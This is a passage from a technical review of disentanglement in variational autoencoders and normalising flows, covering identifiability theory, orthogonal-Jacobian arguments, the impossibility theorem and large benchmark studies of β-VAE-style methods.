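When the factors had equal scales, each restart produced a code at a different, arbitrary angle. Independent component analysis could have recovered these factors, since they were independent and non-Gaussian. The linear VAE failed because it aligns its latents by variance rather than independence.

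Images can have the same problem. In *Local Disentanglement in Variational Auto-Encoders Using Jacobian L1 Regularization*, Rhodes and Lee used pictures of three identical black dots. Moving one dot changes the image as much as moving another, so they expected that a β-VAE could not give each dot its own latents. To fix this, they penalise the sum of the absolute values in the Jacobian, which favours latents that each change only a few pixels. They expect this to help with separate objects but not with changes to the whole image, such as brightness.

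The factors' directions in the data also need not be orthogonal, for example when the factors are voices mixed together in recordings. PCA's directions are always orthogonal, so a linear VAE would generally recover mixtures of the voices.

### From linear decoders to images

The Jacobian of a nonlinear decoder varies from code to code, so the argument applies separately around each image's code. Two later analyses make the link to orthogonality more precise.

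Reizinger, Gresele and colleagues (2022), in *Embrace the Gap*, studied decoders that assume almost no noise in the pixels. They derive that the best encoder then nearly inverts the decoder, and that the ELBO approaches

$$\log p(x)-\Big(\sum_j\log\lVert c_j\rVert-\log|\det J|\Big),$$

where $J$ is the decoder's Jacobian. The term in brackets compares the product of the columns' lengths with the volume they span, and is zero only if the columns are orthogonal. The gap between the ELBO and the evidence therefore acts as a penalty on columns that aren't. For the linear decoder above, with area in place of the determinant, the penalty is 0.06 nats before the 45° rotation and 0.82 nats after it.

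The theory assumes as many latents as pixels, but Reizinger and colleagues also trained an ordinary VAE on images of sprites that varied in horizontal position, vertical position, size and colour. In the best model, the correlations between latents and factors ranged from 0.93 for size to 0.996 for horizontal position. They left out shape and rotation, which they considered problematic factors. They describe the mechanism as only one possible route to disentanglement.

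Allen argues that their proof is invalid. One step assumes that the difference between two squared lengths never exceeds the squared length of the difference, but for the numbers 3 and 2 the first is 5 and the second is 1. A simulation by Reizinger and colleagues does support the formula. They fixed a decoder with non-orthogonal columns and trained only the encoder. As the assumed pixel noise shrank, the ELBO approached the penalised likelihood rather than the plain one.

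Allen's own analysis uses an exact identity. For an encoder that can output any Gaussian, the best covariance matrix $\Sigma_x$ for an image $x$ satisfies

$$\Sigma_x^{-1}=I+\frac{1}{\beta\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\Big[J^\top J-(x-d(z))^\top H\Big],$$

where $d$ is the decoder and $H$ contains its second derivatives. The off-diagonal entries of $J^\top J$ are zero when the columns are orthogonal. A diagonal encoder can satisfy the identity only if the average on the right is diagonal too, which favours decoders with orthogonal columns but doesn't guarantee them. Off-diagonal entries in the two terms can cancel, or they can average out over the codes for an image. The identity also puts no constraint on regions that the encoder doesn't use. Allen suggests that these loopholes may explain why disentanglement in VAEs is inconsistent in practice.

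The identity also suggests why a larger β helps. A larger β broadens the encoder noise, so the pressure towards orthogonal columns covers a larger region around each code. A linear decoder has the same Jacobian everywhere, so a larger region should make no difference. Consistent with this, *Independent Subspace Analysis for Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019) found in linear experiments that changing β did not change the directions of the latents.

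Allen's definition of disentanglement requires the columns to be orthogonal and the length of each column to depend only on its own latent. A disc's size and colour would fail this strict standard even if each had its own latent, because recolouring a large disc changes more pixels than recolouring a small one.

Whether the favoured axes match the factors still depends on the data. Zietlow and colleagues argue that in dSprites and Shapes3D the factors happen to line up with the local principal directions. To test this, they altered every image slightly, preserving the factors but adding a little variance along other directions. The leading VAE-based methods' disentanglement scores dropped drastically. A non-VAE method that learns from the order of images in time did as well as before.

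*Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement* (2022) puts even more weight on the data, attributing disentanglement to an accidental correlation between the factors and the distances between images under the reconstruction loss, rather than to the regularisation term or special algorithmic choices. The results on altered images are consistent with the role of distances. But several experiments have found that changing the encoder distribution affects disentanglement even when the images stay the same, so the choice of algorithm matters too.

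### Replacing the diagonal posterior

Rolínek and colleagues trained a β-VAE on dSprites with a full covariance matrix, so that the encoder could produce tilted ellipses. The average disentanglement score fell from 0.33 ± 0.15 to 0.12 ± 0.06, close to the 0.09 ± 0.04 of a plain autoencoder. The decoder's distance from having orthogonal columns was 0.76 with the diagonal posterior and 1.73 with the full one, compared with 1.86 for a random decoder.

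Allen repeated the comparison on dSprites at several values of β, with five runs each. With diagonal posteriors, MIG and the orthogonality of the columns both broadly rose with β, but with full posteriors neither showed a clear trend. On photographs of celebrities' faces, diagonal posteriors gave clearer traversals than full ones, with reconstructions of similar quality.

In June 2026, Simon and colleagues went further and replaced the diagonal Gaussian with a normalising flow, a network of invertible steps that reshapes a simple distribution into a more complicated one. They call the result a β-FlowVAE. They kept the rest of the architecture, the training procedure and the prior, so the objective still favoured independent latents. These are the averages and spreads over ten random seeds:

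| Dataset | Score | β-VAE | β-FlowVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | DCI disentanglement | 0.188 ± 0.097 | 0.098 ± 0.031 |
| dSprites | MIG | 0.107 ± 0.071 | 0.044 ± 0.019 |
| dSprites | FactorVAE score | 0.652 ± 0.102 | 0.602 ± 0.100 |
| Shapes3D | DCI disentanglement | 0.535 ± 0.303 | 0.184 ± 0.039 |
| Shapes3D | MIG | 0.228 ± 0.179 | 0.062 ± 0.022 |
| Shapes3D | FactorVAE score | 0.839 ± 0.101 | 0.714 ± 0.083 |

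If the spreads are standard deviations, the drop in DCI disentanglement is 2.8 times its standard error on dSprites and 3.6 times on Shapes3D, so these drops are unlikely to be due to chance. The drop in the FactorVAE score on dSprites could be due to chance. The β-VAE's scores also vary widely on Shapes3D, so a diagonal posterior doesn't reliably produce a disentangled code.

A more flexible posterior can match the prior more closely, so Simon and colleagues argue that the β-FlowVAE should have scored higher if independence were the main cause of disentanglement. Their comparison lists disentanglement scores but not each model's total correlation, so they infer the greater independence from the form of the objective. Besides letting the ellipse tilt, a flow allows non-Gaussian distributions and adds a network to train. The full-covariance experiments avoided these extra changes by keeping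 the encoders Gaussian, and they showed the same effect.

### The comparison with normalising flows

A normalising flow can also model data by itself, without a separate encoder and decoder. It maps each data point to a code of the same size, and training maximises the exact likelihood under a prior with independent latents. Simon and colleagues point out that this objective contains the same pressure towards independence as a VAE's. Because the map is invertible, the average loss is

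$$H(x)+\mathrm{TC}(z)+\sum_jD_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_j)\,\|\,p(z_j)\big),$$

where the entropy $H(x)$ is fixed by the data. The other two terms also appear in the VAE's penalty. A flow that fits the data perfectly has a total correlation of zero, yet standard flows don't generally separate factors.

Simon and colleagues compared flows and VAEs on synthetic data with six independent factors:

| Model | DCI disentanglement |
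|---|---|
| Flow | 0.147 ± 0.060 |
| VAE | 0.482 ± 0.154 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.677 ± 0.167 |
| Flow with an orthogonality penalty | 0.889 ± 0.135 |

The plain flow's code contained ample information about the factors, with a DCI informativeness of 0.975. The penalty in the last row measures how far the Jacobian's columns are from orthogonal, as does the one Reizinger and colleagues derived for the VAE. Adding it raised the score sixfold. The test favoured this penalty because the functions that generated the data all had orthogonal Jacobians, but the result is still strong evidence that independence alone does not align latents with factors.

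Independence may still help once something else has selected the axes. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE penalize total correlation more heavily but keep the diagonal posterior. In the ten-seed comparison on dSprites, their DCI disentanglement scores were 0.253 and 0.296, compared with 0.188 for the β-VAE. They also averaged higher on Shapes3D, at 0.676 and 0.654 compared with 0.535, but these differences are small relative to the spread across seeds.

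## Can unlabelled data reveal the right axes?

The diagonal posterior in a VAE favours some axes over others, but it can't guarantee that those axes match the factors. If several different sets of factors could have produced the same images, the factors are not identifiable, and even a perfect algorithm with unlimited images couldn't determine which set was the real one. Factors still count as identifiable if only their order and scale remain undetermined. With a nonlinear decoder, "scale" has to include uneven stretching, because a latent that always rises with the disc's position contains the same information as the position itself.

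Factors cannot be identified from unlabelled images without further assumptions, even if the factors are statistically independent. A version of this result was known decades before the VAE.

### Independence is not enough

Linear ICA works because linear mixtures of independent, non-Gaussian sources are dependent. If the disc's position $p$ and colour $h$ are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the points $(p, h)$ fill a square. Rotating the square by 45° gives a diamond, where the range of one coordinate depends on the value of the other.

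A nonlinear step can remove that dependence. For any given sum $p+h$, the difference $p-h$ is spread evenly between $-(2-|p+h|)$ and $2-|p+h|$. Dividing by this limit gives the code

$$z_1=p+h,\qquad z_2=\frac{p-h}{2-|p+h|}.$$

Now $z_2$ is spread evenly between −1 and 1 whatever the value of $z_1$. The latents are independent, so their total correlation is zero, but each still mixes position with colour.

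Darmois described the general method in the early 1950s, and Hyvärinen and Pajunen extended it in a 1999 paper on nonlinear ICA. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Morioka (2023), in *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Principled Disentanglement in Unsupervised Deep Learning*, state the theorem as follows. For any random list of numbers $x_1,\dots,x_d$, there is a transformation into independent components that are each spread evenly between 0 and 1. One such transformation is

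$$z_i=P(X_i\le x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

which replaces each number with its rank among the data points that share the same earlier numbers.

The first component depends only on $x_1$, which could be the value of a single pixel. If independence is the only criterion, any observed variable could be one of the factors, a consequence that *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls absurd.

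### The impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a related theorem directly about disentanglement. Let $v$ be a list of at least two independent factors with a probability density. Then there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ with two properties:

- $f(v)$ has exactly the same distribution as $v$.
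- Every component of $f(v)$ changes with every factor, at almost every point.

The proof constructs such functions in three steps:

1. Turn each factor into a Gaussian separately, by replacing its value with its rank and the rank with the matching point on the bell curve.
2. Rotate the result so that every new coordinate mixes all the old ones, which leaves the Gaussian distribution unchanged.
3. Turn each coordinate back into the original kind of factor by reversing the first step.

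Take two factors spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a rotation of 45°. With $\Phi$ for the share of the bell curve below a given point, the new coordinates are

$$f_1=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(v_1)-\Phi^{-1}(v_2)}{\sqrt2}\right),\qquad f_2=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(v_1)+\Phi^{-1}(v_2)}{\sqrt2}\right).$$

| Factors | As Gaussians | After the rotation | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
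| (0.9, 0.5) | (1.28, 0) | (0.91, 0.91) | (0.82, 0.82) |
| (0.5, 0.9) | (0, 1.28) | (−0.91, 0.91) | (0.18, 0.82) |
| (0.9, 0.9) | (1.28, 1.28) | (0, 1.81) | (0.50, 0.97) |

The centre stays where it is, but raising the first factor from 0.5 to 0.9 moves both new coordinates from 0.5 to 0.82. Over the whole dataset, the new coordinates are still independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.

Suppose that in one world the factors are $v$ and a renderer $g$ turns them into images, while in another the factors are $f(v)$ and the renderer undoes $f$ before applying $g$. Both worlds produce the same images with the same probabilities, so a method given only images must return the same code in both. That code can be disentangled in at most one of them.

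### What the theorem rules out and what it leaves open

The theorem shows that no method is guaranteed to disentangle every dataset with independent factors from images alone. More images would not help, because the two worlds produce the same distribution of images. A stronger penalty on total correlation would not help either, because total correlation is zero for both sets of factors.

The theorem leaves open whether a method can succeed on a particular kind of data, because it places no limit on how contrived the second renderer can be compared with the first. Locatello and colleagues conclude that success requires inductive biases in both the model and the data. The model's bias must make training select particular solutions, and the data must have a matching structure so that those solutions recover the true factors.

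The VAE's diagonal posterior is a bias of the first kind, and disentanglement fell when Simon and colleagues replaced it with a flexible one.

The theorem covers only independent factors, but Locatello and colleagues expected a similar result for dependent ones. Khemakhem and colleagues prove in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* that a model with any fixed prior is unidentifiable if its decoder is unrestricted. These results do not rule out disentangling with few labels. Locatello (2021) found in *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* that labels for 0.01% to 0.5% of the data were enough on seven datasets.

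### A side variable

The constructions above assume that every image is drawn independently from the same distribution. But video frames come in order, and many datasets record when, where or from whom each item was collected. Such a side variable can make the factors identifiable if their distribution changes with it.

Suppose that researchers film the disc in two sessions, with position and colour independent and Gaussian in both. In the first session, each has a variance of 1. In the second, the disc moves more widely, so its position has a variance of 4 while its colour still has a variance of 1. A code rotated by 45° has independent latents in the first session, but in the second their correlation is

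$$\frac{4-1}{4+1}=0.6.$$

Requiring the latents to be independent in each session therefore rules out the rotated code. The factors must change differently for this to work, because if both variances had risen to 4, the rotated latents would have been independent in both sessions.

Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, sketch a proof for nonlinear renderers. They assume that, apart from a constant, the log-density of factor $i$ in session $\tau$ is $b_i(v_i)+\lambda_{\tau,i}\,q_i(v_i)$, where only the number $\lambda_{\tau,i}$ changes between sessions. If $e$ is the inverse of the renderer, the log-density of an image is then

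$$\log p_\tau(x)=\sum_i\big[b_i(e_i(x))+\lambda_{\tau,i}\,q_i(e_i(x))\big]+\log|\det J_e(x)|,$$

again apart from a constant. Subtracting the same expression for session 0 cancels the Jacobian term and every $b_i$, because neither depends on the session. What remains is a weighted sum of the functions $q_i(e_i(x))$.

Any other model that fits the data must produce the same sums. If there are more sessions than factors, and the sessions differ enough from one another, that model's functions must be linear mixtures of the true ones. If the factors are also independent over the whole dataset, linear ICA can undo the mixing.

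Khemakhem and colleagues applied this idea to the VAE. Their model, the iVAE, replaces the fixed prior with one that depends on a side variable $u$:

$$p(z\mid u)=\prod_j p(z_j\mid u).$$

The side variable can be a class label, a time index, earlier data points or another measurement taken at the same moment. The theory allows noisy images and fewer latents than pixels. It also doesn't require the factors to be independent over the whole dataset. To recover single factors, however, the side variable must generally change more about their distributions than the means.

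Even then, the method recovers only the function $q_i$ of each factor. If the side variable changes only the variance of a Gaussian factor, $q_i$ is the square of that factor. A disc at the left edge then gets the same code as one at the right edge.

The order of the data in time can also help when the distribution of the factors never changes. If two factors are independent, each is also independent of the other's past values, so every time lag adds a constraint that a wrong code is likely to violate. The existing proofs require each factor to depend strongly enough on its own past, in a non-Gaussian way. In an illustration by Hyvärinen and colleagues, a VAE failed to separate four nonlinearly mixed signals, but a method based on their temporal structure recovered them.

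Some side variables are easier to obtain than others. Somebody has to supply class labels, whereas the frames of a video already come in order. Methods that train on pairs of related images, covered in a later section, use similar information.

### Sparse influence

Other assumptions restrict how the factors affect the data. One is that each factor affects only some of the observed variables. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) calls these variables the factor's dependency footprint.

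Suppose one factor affects the first three of six observed variables and another affects the last three. The decoder's Jacobian then has six nonzero entries. If we rotate the code by 45°, each new latent mixes both factors and affects all six variables, so the Jacobian has 12 nonzero entries. Choosing the code whose Jacobian has the fewest nonzero entries recovers the factors.

The same test works if one footprint contains the other. With footprints of six and three variables, the rotation raises the count from nine to 12. If both factors affect all six variables, the count is 12 before and after, so sparsity doesn't distinguish the right axes from the rotated ones.

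In their October 2026 paper, Zheng and colleagues proved that each latent equals one factor, apart from order and sign, if no two footprints are identical and the effects of different factors on a variable don't cancel in fixed proportions everywhere. Earlier conditions were stricter. Several excluded any footprint that lies inside another, which is a serious restriction for images because lighting can affect every pixel, so its footprint can contain all the others.

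The theorem needs a code that is already a rotation of the factors. Zheng and colleagues obtain one from LeJEPA, a network without a decoder that learns to predict the code of the next observation from the current one. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero had proved that ideal training of this kind recovers the factors up to a rotation if they are independent Gaussians that change over time in the same simple way. DSReg then finds the rotation in three steps:

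1. Choose a sample of codes and, around each, fit a linear regression that predicts the observed variables from the latents.
2. Treat the regression coefficients as estimates of the Jacobian.
3. Find the rotation that minimises the sum of their absolute values.

The sum of absolute values is easier to minimise than the number of nonzero entries, but minimising it can in principle give a different rotation. In simulations, DSReg recovered the factors almost perfectly whenever their footprints differed, including when one footprint contained another. When two factors had identical footprints, it separated them from the other factors but not from each other.

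DSReg also came close to a perfect MCC on a version of Shapes3D with Gaussian factors. On a version of dSprites, it beat β-VAE and β-TCVAE, but its result was limited because the starting code was only partly a rotation of the factors. All the test data were simulated or rendered.

DSReg needs no labels, but it relies on the order of the observations and assumes Gaussian factors as well as sparsity. It doesn't train an autoencoder, although its last stage could be applied to any code known to be a linear mixture of the factors.

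Small details can determine whether an image dataset meets the footprint condition. Moving our disc changes the red, green and blue values of the pixels it crosses. Recolouring it from red through purple to blue changes only the red and blue values, so the footprints differ. If the disc varied from black to white instead, both factors would affect all three values of every pixel the disc can reach. The footprints would be identical, though a person could tell position and brightness apart just as easily.

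### Orthogonal influence

A VAE favours decoders whose Jacobian has orthogonal columns, as explained in the previous section. If the true renderer has the same property, orthogonality can also help identify the factors.

It excludes the rival world from the worked example. Suppose the true renderer is linear and has orthogonal columns of equal length. The rival renderer has to undo the three-step construction first, and undoing it distorts the angles. Its columns are still orthogonal at the centre, but they meet at about 133° where the true factors are (0.9, 0.5).

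The condition must leave some freedom in the lengths of the Jacobian's columns. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti show that if a smooth map has as many outputs as inputs, and its Jacobian's columns are orthogonal and all have length 1, the map must be linear apart from a constant shift. Images have more pixels than factors, so a renderer that preserves distances can still be curved. A later section describes a method that combines distance-preserving decoders with linear ICA.

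*On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA with Unconditional Priors* had already explored using orthogonal Jacobian columns instead of side variables when the factors are independent. Simon and colleagues extended this approach in two propositions. In both, the renderer is smooth and invertible, so the image determines the factors, and the renderer's Jacobian has orthogonal columns at every point.

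- **Proposition 1:** If the factors are independent and at most one is Gaussian, they are identifiable, apart from their order and the scale of each.
- **Proposition 2:** The factors are identifiable in the same sense even if they are dependent, provided that each has a bounded range and every combination of their values can occur.

Proposition 2 places a condition on the support, the set of combinations that occur. Position and colour may be strongly correlated, but discs of every colour must occur at every position.

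The support matters because orthogonality alone isn't enough to distinguish between some sets of axes. For example, we can describe a ball's position on a rectangular field by its distances along the two sides, or by its distance and direction from a fixed point. Both descriptions have orthogonal columns, but only the distances along the sides can take every combination of values, because the possible distances from the fixed point depend on the direction. If the field were a wedge cut from a ring around the fixed point, distance and direction would be the pair that can take every combination.

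The proof compares two renderers that satisfy the assumptions and produce the same images. Let $k$ be the function that converts one set of factors into the other. Its Jacobian has the form

$$J_k=D_1^{-1}RD_2,$$

where $D_1$ and $D_2$ are diagonal matrices that only rescale factors, and $R$ is a rotation, possibly with a reflection, that may change from point to point. The aim is to show that $R$ only reorders the factors and flips their signs:

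1. Since every combination can occur, we can stretch each factor's scale so that both sets of factors fill a box.
2. The function $k$ must map the faces of one box to the faces of the other, and edges to edges.
3. Along an edge, $R$ can therefore only reorder factors and flip signs, so it stays constant when one factor at a time moves away from a corner.
4. A further assumption rules out variation in $R$ that appears only when several factors change together. With the smoothness condition, it makes $R$ constant throughout the box.

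The proof of Proposition 1 first uses the factors' independence to rescale them to equal variance. One fixed rotation can remain, and the assumption that at most one factor is Gaussian rules it out, as in linear ICA.

The assumption in step 4 is easy to overlook because orthogonality doesn't imply it. Simon and colleagues justify it by arguing that if an effect belonged to several factors jointly but to none of them separately, the factors would not be truly distinct. The assumption is difficult to check on a dataset because it concerns pairs of possible renderers, not the images.

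### The test with 720 models

To test the propositions, Simon and colleagues generated data from three, six or nine factors, which were either independent or dependent. They used two families of renderers with orthogonal columns. All the columns had equal length at any given point in one family, but could differ in length in the other. For the dependent factors, they mixed a complicated distribution with a uniform distribution over the whole box, typically in a ratio of three to one, so that every combination could occur.

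They trained 720 normalising flows, 30 for each of the 24 combinations, with and without a penalty on non-orthogonal columns. The flows without the penalty fitted the data as well as the others but consistently failed to recover the factors, as expected from the impossibility theorem. The flows with the penalty often recovered the factors almost perfectly, and did about as well with dependent factors as with independent ones.

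In the comparison with VAEs from the previous section, which used six independent factors, MCC ranked the models in the same order as DCI disentanglement:

| Model | MCC |
|---|---|
| Flow | 0.71 ± 0.05 |
| VAE | 0.82 ± 0.09 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.89 ± 0.08 |
| Flow with the orthogonality penalty | 0.96 ± 0.05 |

Results were worse with nine factors. Simon and colleagues attribute this to the optimisation, because training sometimes ended with a code folded onto itself, which violates the theory's assumptions. They also describe an extra penalty that keeps points near the boundary of the data in the right place. This penalty requires some prior knowledge of the factors' range.

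These conditions favoured the theory, because every renderer had orthogonal columns and each observation had only as many numbers as there were factors. The penalty requires the full Jacobian at every training step, which takes too much computation for images.

### Do real images meet the assumptions?

Some pairs of factors, such as the disc's position and colour, change images in orthogonal directions, but others don't. Turning up a lamp brightens an object and the wall behind it, while painting the object a lighter shade brightens only the object. Both changes brighten the object's pixels, so their directions are not orthogonal, although a person would call lighting and paint separate concepts. An orthogonal code could instead store the brightness of the object and the brightness of the wall. The theory doesn't cover discrete factors, such as the three shapes in dSprites, because images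 have no rate of change with respect to them.

Simon and colleagues treat orthogonality as part of the definition of a concept rather than a property to verify in each dataset. This makes the theory consistent, but it means the propositions guarantee only the recovery of factors with orthogonal effects, which may not be the factors that people would name.

The theory requires that every combination of factor values can occur. The standard test datasets meet this requirement, except that their factors vary in discrete steps, but collections of photographs often don't. Simon and colleagues give the example of altitude and temperature, which are correlated even though a mountain can have a heated room on it. A few such exceptions are enough to satisfy the theory if they cover the whole range. If two factors never vary separately in the data, the images can't show that they are two factors.

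Simon and colleagues present their result as a challenge to the claim that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible. The result is consistent with the impossibility theorem, which concerns arbitrary renderers and explicitly allows for success with suitable inductive biases. The orthogonality penalty is such a bias in the model, and it matches the structure of the data, which come from an orthogonal renderer with a complete support.

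Unlabelled images can sometimes refute these assumptions but can't confirm them. The assumptions are refuted, for example, if no orthogonal decoder with a complete support fits the images. But a decoder that fits perfectly and satisfies every condition could still have the wrong axes, because the true renderer might be one of the non-orthogonal decoders that produce exactly the same images.

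## How reliable were the standard methods when thousands of models were trained?

Locatello and colleagues published their impossibility theorem together with a large experiment that tested whether the standard methods happen to work on ordinary image datasets. The experiment was a turning point for the field because it compared the methods' penalties under identical conditions, whereas earlier papers had introduced them one at a time.

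Locatello and colleagues trained β-VAE, AnnealedVAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and both versions of DIP-VAE. Each method has a constant that sets the strength of its penalty, and they tried six values of it, for example β values ranging from 1 to 16. For each combination of method, strength and dataset, they trained 50 models that differed only in the random seed, which sets the random choices in training, such as the network's starting weights.

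The first version of the study, from 2019, covered over 12,000 models and seven datasets, according to the paper *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020). The extended version of 2020 added the MPI3D dataset, which brought the total to over 14,000 models. The original seven datasets were dSprites, Shapes3D, Cars3D, SmallNORB and three variants of dSprites. The variants gave the shapes random colours, added a noisy background, or placed the shapes on patches of Munch's painting *The Scream*.

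All the models otherwise had the same setup, with a convolutional encoder and decoder, ten latents, and 300,000 training steps on batches of 64 images. Repeating the whole experiment would take one graphics processor about 2.9 years.

### How much depended on luck

No method was consistently better than the others. Locatello and colleagues predicted each model's disentanglement scores from its method alone, which explained 37% of the variance on average. Method and regularization strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% was variation between runs that differed only in their random seed. With a good seed, a model with a badly chosen strength often scored higher than a model that had a well-chosen strength but a bad seed.

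These averages match the datasets and scores of the 2019 version. The full table from 2020, which also includes MPI3D and the IRS score, averages 43% and 64%. The shares also vary widely between datasets, as the figures for DCI disentanglement show:

| Dataset | Explained by method | Explained by method and strength | Left to the seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 43% | 77% | 23% |
| dSprites, random colours | 39% | 80% | 20% |
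| dSprites, noisy background | 21% | 42% | 58% |
| dSprites, *The Scream* | 50% | 74% | 26% |
| Shapes3D | 21% | 79% | 21% |
| MPI3D | 59% | 81% | 19% |
| Cars3D | 38% | 67% | 33% |
| SmallNORB | 73% | 90% | 10% |

How much method and strength explain also depends on the score. On Cars3D, they explained 67% of the variance in DCI disentanglement but only 5% of the variance in the BetaVAE score. These percentages also depend on which strengths the researchers tried, since a wider range would probably have made strength look more important.

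Results still vary with the random seed. *Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the codes of VAEs and β-VAEs looked markedly different from one seed to another. The paper uses ten seeds to train each model but, for each family of models, reports only the seed with the lowest reconstruction error. It acknowledges that this shows the best case and not what a user should expect.

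### Sampled codes and mean codes

Most of the penalties act on a VAE's sampled codes, which include the encoder's noise, but researchers normally use the mean codes after training. Locatello and colleagues encoded 10,000 images both ways, fitted a Gaussian to each set of codes and computed each Gaussian's total correlation.

For β-VAE and β-TCVAE, a stronger penalty lowered the total correlation of the sampled codes on every dataset, as intended, but substantially raised that of the mean codes. FactorVAE's mean codes showed a smaller rise. DIP-VAE-I, whose penalty acts on the mean codes, kept them uncorrelated. DIP-VAE-II did so on Shapes3D but not on dSprites or MPI3D.

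An example from *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations* shows how noise can hide a correlation. Suppose that the mean of the second latent is always a tenth of the mean of the first:

| | Variance of the mean | Variance of the noise | Variance of the sampled latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First latent | 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| Second latent | 0.01 | 1 | 1.01 |

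The means are perfectly correlated, so their total correlation is infinite. The sampled latents have a correlation of 0.1/1.01, or about 0.1, and a total correlation of about 0.005 nats. The second latent has almost collapsed into noise, but its mean is still a scaled-down copy of the first latent's mean. Correlation ignores scale, so the copy's small size does not lower the correlation between the means. A stronger penalty pushes more latents towards collapse, which probably explains part of the rise that Locatello and colleagues observed.

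The same paper proves that, for Gaussian means, the total correlation of the mean code can rise without limit while that of the sampled code stays below a fixed limit. It proposes penalizing the encoder's noise, which keeps the sampled code close to the mean code. Models trained with this penalty had mean codes with much lower total correlation, though lower total correlation doesn't guarantee disentanglement.

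### Objections to the shared setup

Giving every method the same architecture and training settings made the comparison fair, but it may have put some methods at a disadvantage. The large study used batches of 64 images, whereas Chen and colleagues had used 2,048 for β-TCVAE and Kumar and colleagues had used 400 for DIP-VAE. Locatello and colleagues point out that β-TCVAE had also performed well with small batches in Chen and colleagues' tests. But *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations* reports that β-TCVAE can unintentionally switch off latents, and that its estimate of total correlation becomes less accurate as the number of latents grows.

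The range of strengths may also have been too narrow. Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019) re-examined many of the same models in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* and concluded that none of the six strengths suited FactorVAE or either version of DIP-VAE on dSprites. Locatello and colleagues had fixed the values in advance so that the results couldn't influence the choice, and accept that some methods might have done better with other values.

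Duan and colleagues also object to scores that accept only one list of factors. A person might describe a colour by its hue and saturation, while a computer stores it as amounts of red, green and blue. Both descriptions are valid, but a model that learns one gets a low score if the labels use the other.

The architecture also affects disentanglement. *Spatial Broadcast Decoder* (2019) replaced the usual decoder with one that receives a copy of the code at every pixel, together with the pixel's coordinates. The test images varied only in an object's horizontal and vertical position, and the training set left out a region of positions. The code was highly entangled with the usual decoder but almost linear in the two positions with the new one, even in the missing region.

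These objections weaken any ranking of the six methods. Better settings might also have reduced the differences between seeds, but a user with unlabelled images would still need a way to find those settings.

### Choosing a model without labels

Locatello and colleagues looked for a reliable way to choose well-disentangled models without labels and didn't find one. No penalty strength was best across datasets. Quantities that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error, the ELBO and the total correlation of the sampled code, had no consistent relationship with the disentanglement scores.

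They also tried choosing the method and strength on a labelled dataset and using them on another. The transferred choice did at least as well as a random one 59.6% of the time when they used the same score on both datasets, and 52.7% when they used different scores. Ties counted as successes, so picking at random from the 36 configurations would reach about 51%. Good settings transferred consistently only between dSprites and its coloured version. Gondal and colleagues got rates above 70%, but they transferred settings between renderings and photographs of the same scene. Even with a good setting, the user still doesn't know which seeds worked.

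Duan and colleagues proposed a method for choosing models by comparing training runs with each other. It relies on the explanation by Rolínek and colleagues of why VAEs disentangle. If the diagonal posterior favours one set of axes for a given dataset, successful runs should find the same axes, while unsuccessful runs can be entangled in many different ways. Their method, Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR), has four steps:

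1. Train models with several settings and several seeds for each setting.
2. Pair each model with others that have the same setting but different seeds.
3. Score how closely the latents in each pair of models match one to one.
4. Give each model the median of its pairwise scores.

For the third step, let $R_{ab}$ be the similarity between latent $a$ of one model and latent $b$ of the other, measured by the absolute rank correlation or by lasso regression. The pairwise score is

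$$\frac{1}{d_1+d_2}\left[\sum_b\frac{\max_a R_{ab}^2}{\sum_a R_{ab}}+\sum_a\frac{\max_b R_{ab}^2}{\sum_b R_{ab}}\right],$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the numbers of latents that haven't collapsed in each model, and the outer sums include only those latents. If two models both store the disc's position and colour separately, each latent has one perfect match and the score is 1. If one of them has learned the sum-and-difference code instead, every similarity is about 0.71. Each fraction is then 0.5/1.41, and the score is about 0.35.

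Duan and colleagues tested UDR on 5,400 models, including 3,600 from the large study. Its rankings had an average correlation of 0.54 with those of four scores that need labels, or 0.60 when the researchers also compared models with different settings. The four scores had an average correlation of 0.67 with one another, so UDR agreed with them almost as well as they agreed among themselves. In one test, the correlation rose from 0.51 with five comparisons per model to 0.61 with 45.

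UDR can't detect a single good model among bad ones, because it scores each model by its similarity to others. It often gives higher scores to models that encode only some of the factors, since these tend to separate them more cleanly. It can also score models highly when they have all learned the same wrong axes, and it requires training many models. Locatello and colleagues suggest using UDR to find stable settings, but they still describe model selection without labels as unsolved.

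### What repeats between training runs

Two runs can organise the data in much the same way even if their individual latents don't match. Tognaccini, Saetta and Iaccarino (2026) found this in *Physically Organized Latent Spaces in Unsupervised Autoencoders*, where they trained plain autoencoders on aerodynamic data and compared four runs for each dataset.

Tognaccini and colleagues' simplest dataset contained the pressure along thin wing sections for 55 combinations of two factors, the wing's curvature and the angle at which it meets the air. Each run had two latents and arranged the 55 codes in a grid, but the grids' orientations and shapes differed between runs. A linear regression on the two latents recovered both factors with an $R^2$ of at least 0.9999. Rotating, reflecting and uniformly scaling the codes to match the true factors left errors of 16% to 35%. When they also allowed uneven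 stretching and slanting, the largest error was 0.3%.

Every run was therefore highly explicit, but the latents were not reproducible, as expected without a diagonal posterior. The problem was also easy, because the pressure depends linearly on both factors and principal component analysis found the same arrangement.

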